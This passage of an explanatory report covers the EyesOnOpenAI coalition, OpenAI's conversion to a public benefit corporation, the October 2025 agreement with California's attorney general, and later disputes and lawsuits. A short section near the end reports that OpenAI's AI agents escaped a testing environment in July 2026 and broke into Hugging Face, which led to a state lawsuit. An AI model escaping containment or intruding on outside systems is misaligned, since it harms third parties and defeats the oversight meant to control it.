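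Aguilar called the members impressive but the commission "a calculated distraction from the core problem," in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*. He had a point, because advice on how to spend charitable money does not settle how much the charity is owed or who should hold it. The commission's report went somewhat further than its brief suggested, recommending more transparency and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial interests, as well as a fund for community groups. The advice was not binding, and the commission disbanded after delivering it.

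One of the commission's first steps was to ask a long list of nonprofits for their views. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that this outreach had included all the petitioners, and that OpenAI hoped to stay "in dialogue" with them. In the same reply, they compared the coalition's positions to those of OpenAI's competitors.

In December 2025, OpenAI's foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits from the fund the commission had recommended. PICO California, which had signed both the letter and the petition, was due to receive $450,000. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation, another signatory, called the overall sum "embarrassingly small." There is no sign that the grant has kept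 PICO from speaking out, although a group that hopes for a second grant may feel pressure to hold back criticism even if the terms of the first allow it.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI also used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from its critics. The Chronicle reports that OpenAI was looking for links to Musk when it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal communications about their organizing and funding. According to a timeline in TIME, at least seven advocacy groups received subpoenas, including the foundation. Bell told the magazine, "It sure looks like it's an attempt to intimidate folks."

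Parties to a lawsuit can lawfully demand relevant documents from outsiders, and the coalition's overlap with Musk gave OpenAI some reason to ask whether he was involved. But a demand for communications about a group's organizing and funding can expose its plans and supporters even if the group has no connection to Musk. A nonprofit also has to spend time and money on lawyers to respond. Ross, who had advised OpenAI on the commission, called the subpoenas "distressing."

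### The name, the spokespeople and the numbers

The coalition had no distinctive name when it sent the letter and the petition, and Aguilar and Bracy did not use one in their CalMatters commentary. The earliest dated use of the name EyesOnOpenAI appears to be in a 4 August 2025 press release from Encode (2025), a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. The release introduced the "newly-named EyesOnOpenAI Coalition" as a co-organizer of an open letter asking OpenAI for more transparency. Writers have since used the name for the earlier campaign too. For example, Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI’s Nonprofit Governance* credits EyesOnOpenAI with requesting an investigation.

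Blackwell and Aguilar, whom Encode identifies as co-chair, were the coalition's most prominent voices in the spring of 2025. Bracy has since taken a larger role, and told the Chronicle that OpenAI's foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program." Teri Olle of Economic Security California spoke for the coalition when it filed the petition. Her organization's national parent, the Economic Security Project, signed the original letter and published a later coalition statement.

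The coalition's descriptions of its size vary. It claimed over 50 organizations in April 2025, and Encode said more than 60 in August. The Chronicle repeated the higher number in January 2026, but Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) gave "over 50" in May, as did Aguilar and Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) in July.

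"Over 50" also fits the 59 organizations that signed the petition, so these figures do not show that the coalition shrank. Encode described the members as groups that had "spoken up about the restructuring in letters" to Bonta, so an organization could count as a member after signing once, even if it took no further part. Adding the four organizations that signed only in January to the 59 from April gives 63, which may be the source of "more than 60".

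## What became of the demands

OpenAI's announcement on 5 May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control did not satisfy the coalition. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation said he was glad OpenAI was responding but it had not dealt with "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit." The coalition repeated its demands for an investigation and an independent holder of the assets. Bonta's office kept negotiating with OpenAI for almost six months, then accepted the new plan with conditions.

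### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office signed the memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. OpenAI made a list of commitments, and in return Bonta's office promised not to object to the recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced very similar terms the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

As OpenAI had promised in May, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can remove them. It holds these powers through a special class of shares, Class N. The PBC also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

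According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The foundation holds about 26 percent of the shares, so the other shareholders would need roughly nine-tenths of their own votes to remove a director it supported. The foundation would then appoint the replacement.

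The nonprofit's strongest powers concern safety. Its Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and can halt the release of an AI model even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the committee's exact powers, which OpenAI has not published.

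OpenAI also agreed that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

Bonta kept a role under the memorandum. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California, and Bonta may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review any of these steps. The notice gives him time to go to court but not a veto. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms.

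### The 26 percent stake

The foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. In January 2025, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was discussing a stake of about $30 billion for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain calculated that this would have been between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

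The stake also exceeded the $97.4 billion minimum in the coalition's petition, but mainly because OpenAI had become more valuable. At the April 2025 valuation of $300 billion, 26 percent would have been worth $78 billion. The comparison with $97.4 billion is imperfect because that was the Musk group's bid for all of the nonprofit's assets, presumably including control, while the foundation received its shares and kept a good deal of control.

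In exchange, the foundation gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. It received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. A tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion, and the foundation's 26 percent about $1.3 trillion if new share issues had not diluted it. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or what the old caps were, so Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the foundation had gained more than it gave up. The group also worried that the warrant would give the foundation a reason to favor speed over caution.

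Most of this wealth consists of shares in one company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the coalition planned to press the foundation to diversify, in case AI valuations fell. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it does not have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year as private foundations do. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that this was less than 1 percent of the foundation's stake, which by September was worth close to $200 billion.

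### The investigation and the coalition's part in it

Bonta only partly met the letter's demand for an investigation. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that his office had spent a year and a half on a "robust investigation" of OpenAI's first plan and then its revised one. The coalition had also wanted him to examine OpenAI's past operations, including the transfer of assets in 2019, but he did not mention these in his statement, and the memorandum contains no findings about them.

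In a May 2026 press release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition called itself "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate, and said the investigation led OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. The dates do not support the claim that it helped prompt the investigation. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, and The Markup (2025) described Bonta's investigation as ongoing six days before the coalition sent its letter, in which it thanked him for that inquiry.

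It is more plausible that the coalition helped to change the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also credited civic leaders, and the coalition was one of their largest organized groups. But the former employees, Meta and Musk were also pressing the attorneys general or OpenAI over the plan, and there is no good way to separate their influence from the coalition's.

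The agreement's terms suggest that the former employees' arguments mattered at least as much as the coalition's. Several of the main terms, including the priority of the mission in safety decisions and a PBC board with an independent majority, resemble the safeguards that Not For Private Gain listed in April. The memorandum does not include the coalition's most distinctive demand, a transfer of the assets to independent charities.

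### Court action

Bonta did not go to court to stop the restructuring. The coalition had asked him to block it only until the charitable assets were safe, so whether he refused this demand depends on whether the agreement protects them.

Bonta thought it did, saying the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stayed in California. Staying in California has little to do with charity law, although it keeps OpenAI close to the office that supervises it. The memorandum also mentions the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state. Bonta might have won stronger terms in a lawsuit, but no court had ruled on a case like this one, and he could have lost. By settling, he obtained enforceable commitments without that risk.

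### The independent valuation

The letter's demand for an independent valuation went largely unmet in California. Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object partly because OpenAI had represented that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. He stated in the memorandum that he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's representations and on information from OpenAI and its advisers. The memorandum also refers to Bonta's own advisers, but it does not name them or give any valuation by them.

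Delaware Attorney General Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her aims and retained the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser to analyze the transaction. In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that "no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received fair value," which leaves out Moelis's review.

Jennings did not say in her announcement what Moelis thought the nonprofit's old interest was worth, or whether the bank had judged the exchange fair. Her decision not to object suggests that the bank found no serious problem, but the public cannot check its work. A safer claim for Aguilar and Bracy would have been that neither attorney general had announced an independent appraisal.

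### Independent governance

The coalition objected most strongly to the overlap between the boards of the nonprofit and the PBC. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, every nonprofit director except Kolter sat on both. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Aguilar said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee.

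The objection is central because the foundation's main power is to choose and dismiss the PBC's directors, and nearly all of the people who hold that power would be judging themselves. Taylor defended the close connection by saying that the nonprofit would have more to spend as the company succeeded. That is true, but this financial tie also gives the nonprofit's directors a reason to be lenient with the company.

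Not For Private Gain shared the concern but called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. The nonprofit now had a veto on safety, and the attorneys general could take action if its directors neglected their duty to use it. The group still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's mission. It regretted that directors could weigh shareholders' interests in decisions on matters such as lobbying, and that the PBC's board would decide which of its own members counted as independent.

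The two groups judged the outcome differently mainly because they had wanted different things. The former employees had hoped to preserve the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit kept part of it. The coalition's priority was independence from the company, but Bonta obtained only the promise of a second director who would not sit on the PBC's board. This met a small part of the letter's governance demand, and Bonta did not adopt the petition's stricter version.

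### The Musk trial and the Cerebras contract

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026, and on 6 May the coalition used new material from the trial in a letter asking Bonta to revisit the agreement. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition said that OpenAI's leaders had judged possible structures by what they personally stood to gain, and that the trial record showed poor accounting for the nonprofit's assets. It also questioned whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board, citing text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives. The coalition again asked for an independent valuation, this time before OpenAI offered shares to the public, and for a review of the foundation's governance.

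Aguilar said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. That would matter legally, because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed everything material to his review. The coalition would need to show that a particular omission affected his decision, which is harder than showing that OpenAI's executives had mixed motives.

Later that month the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had waited too long to sue. The verdict cleared an obstacle to the share offering, but it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises.

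About a week after the verdict, the coalition wrote to Bonta again about Cerebras Systems, a chip company that had agreed to supply OpenAI with computing hardware. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and cited California's rules for approving transactions in which a charity's directors have a financial interest. The coalition asked Bonta to investigate the contract and to find out whether OpenAI had kept details from him.

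The financial interests in the contract, which the coalition later valued at $20 billion, are a legitimate concern. The legal argument is less certain because the buyer was presumably OpenAI's for-profit business, and the coalition would have to explain why rules for a charity's own transactions apply to it. OpenAI also signed the contract about two months after the memorandum, so the charge of withholding details depends on how far the talks had gone by October 2025.

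### The letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission

By July, OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork to go public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. That month the coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share offerings, to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its structure.

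Aguilar and Bracy now presented the nonprofit's powers as a danger to investors. They pointed out that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board through its Class N stock, and that a court might one day order the company to give the nonprofit more equity. This seems to conflict with the coalition's complaint that the nonprofit is too weak to restrain the company. The two claims could both be true, since a board that has never used its powers may still use them, and investors would want to know that.

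They also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in answer to a public records request. They did not say what the investigation concerned. It was probably not the security incident that led to Bonta's later lawsuit, because OpenAI disclosed that incident only one day before their article appeared on 22 July. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI was reportedly planning the offering for 2027 or sooner, and asked the company to confirm that the foundation would keep its powers afterward.

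### The first year under the agreement

A year after the memorandum, critics published an assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*. The *Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It has no byline, but it is almost certainly the work of EyesOnOpenAI, because its writers refer to the May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own and quote its criticism of the board.

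OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who was not on the PBC's board. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined in July, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

The coalition overstated two other points. It wrote that OpenAI had dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission, but the memorandum ties the mission to the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring. It also wrote that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The actual term is looser and requires the PBC to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs.

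Not For Private Gain had reviewed the agreement in more detail in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five of twenty commitments and presumed it compliant on eight more. It listed three as potential breaches: those on the priority of the mission in safety decisions, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of the PBC's directors. Kolter had testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, which is the best public evidence that the committee's powers are real. But Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

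The safety terms faced their most serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required." OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the safety committee, which had the power to intervene but could hardly have used it without being told.

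### Bonta's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation after the attack (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Bonta was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

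The investigation itself had become a point of dispute. Bonta said OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but if it is accurate, it also matters for the memorandum, because Bonta's oversight of the nonprofit depends on OpenAI giving him complete information.

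The lawsuit differs from the charity case that the coalition had sought. On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not charitable-trust law or the memorandum. The cited laws apply to any business, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against an AI company with no nonprofit parent.

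But he named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC, so a large judgment could cost the charity money, either directly or by lowering the value of its shares. The memorandum preserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so Bonta can still bring a separate claim over the charitable assets.
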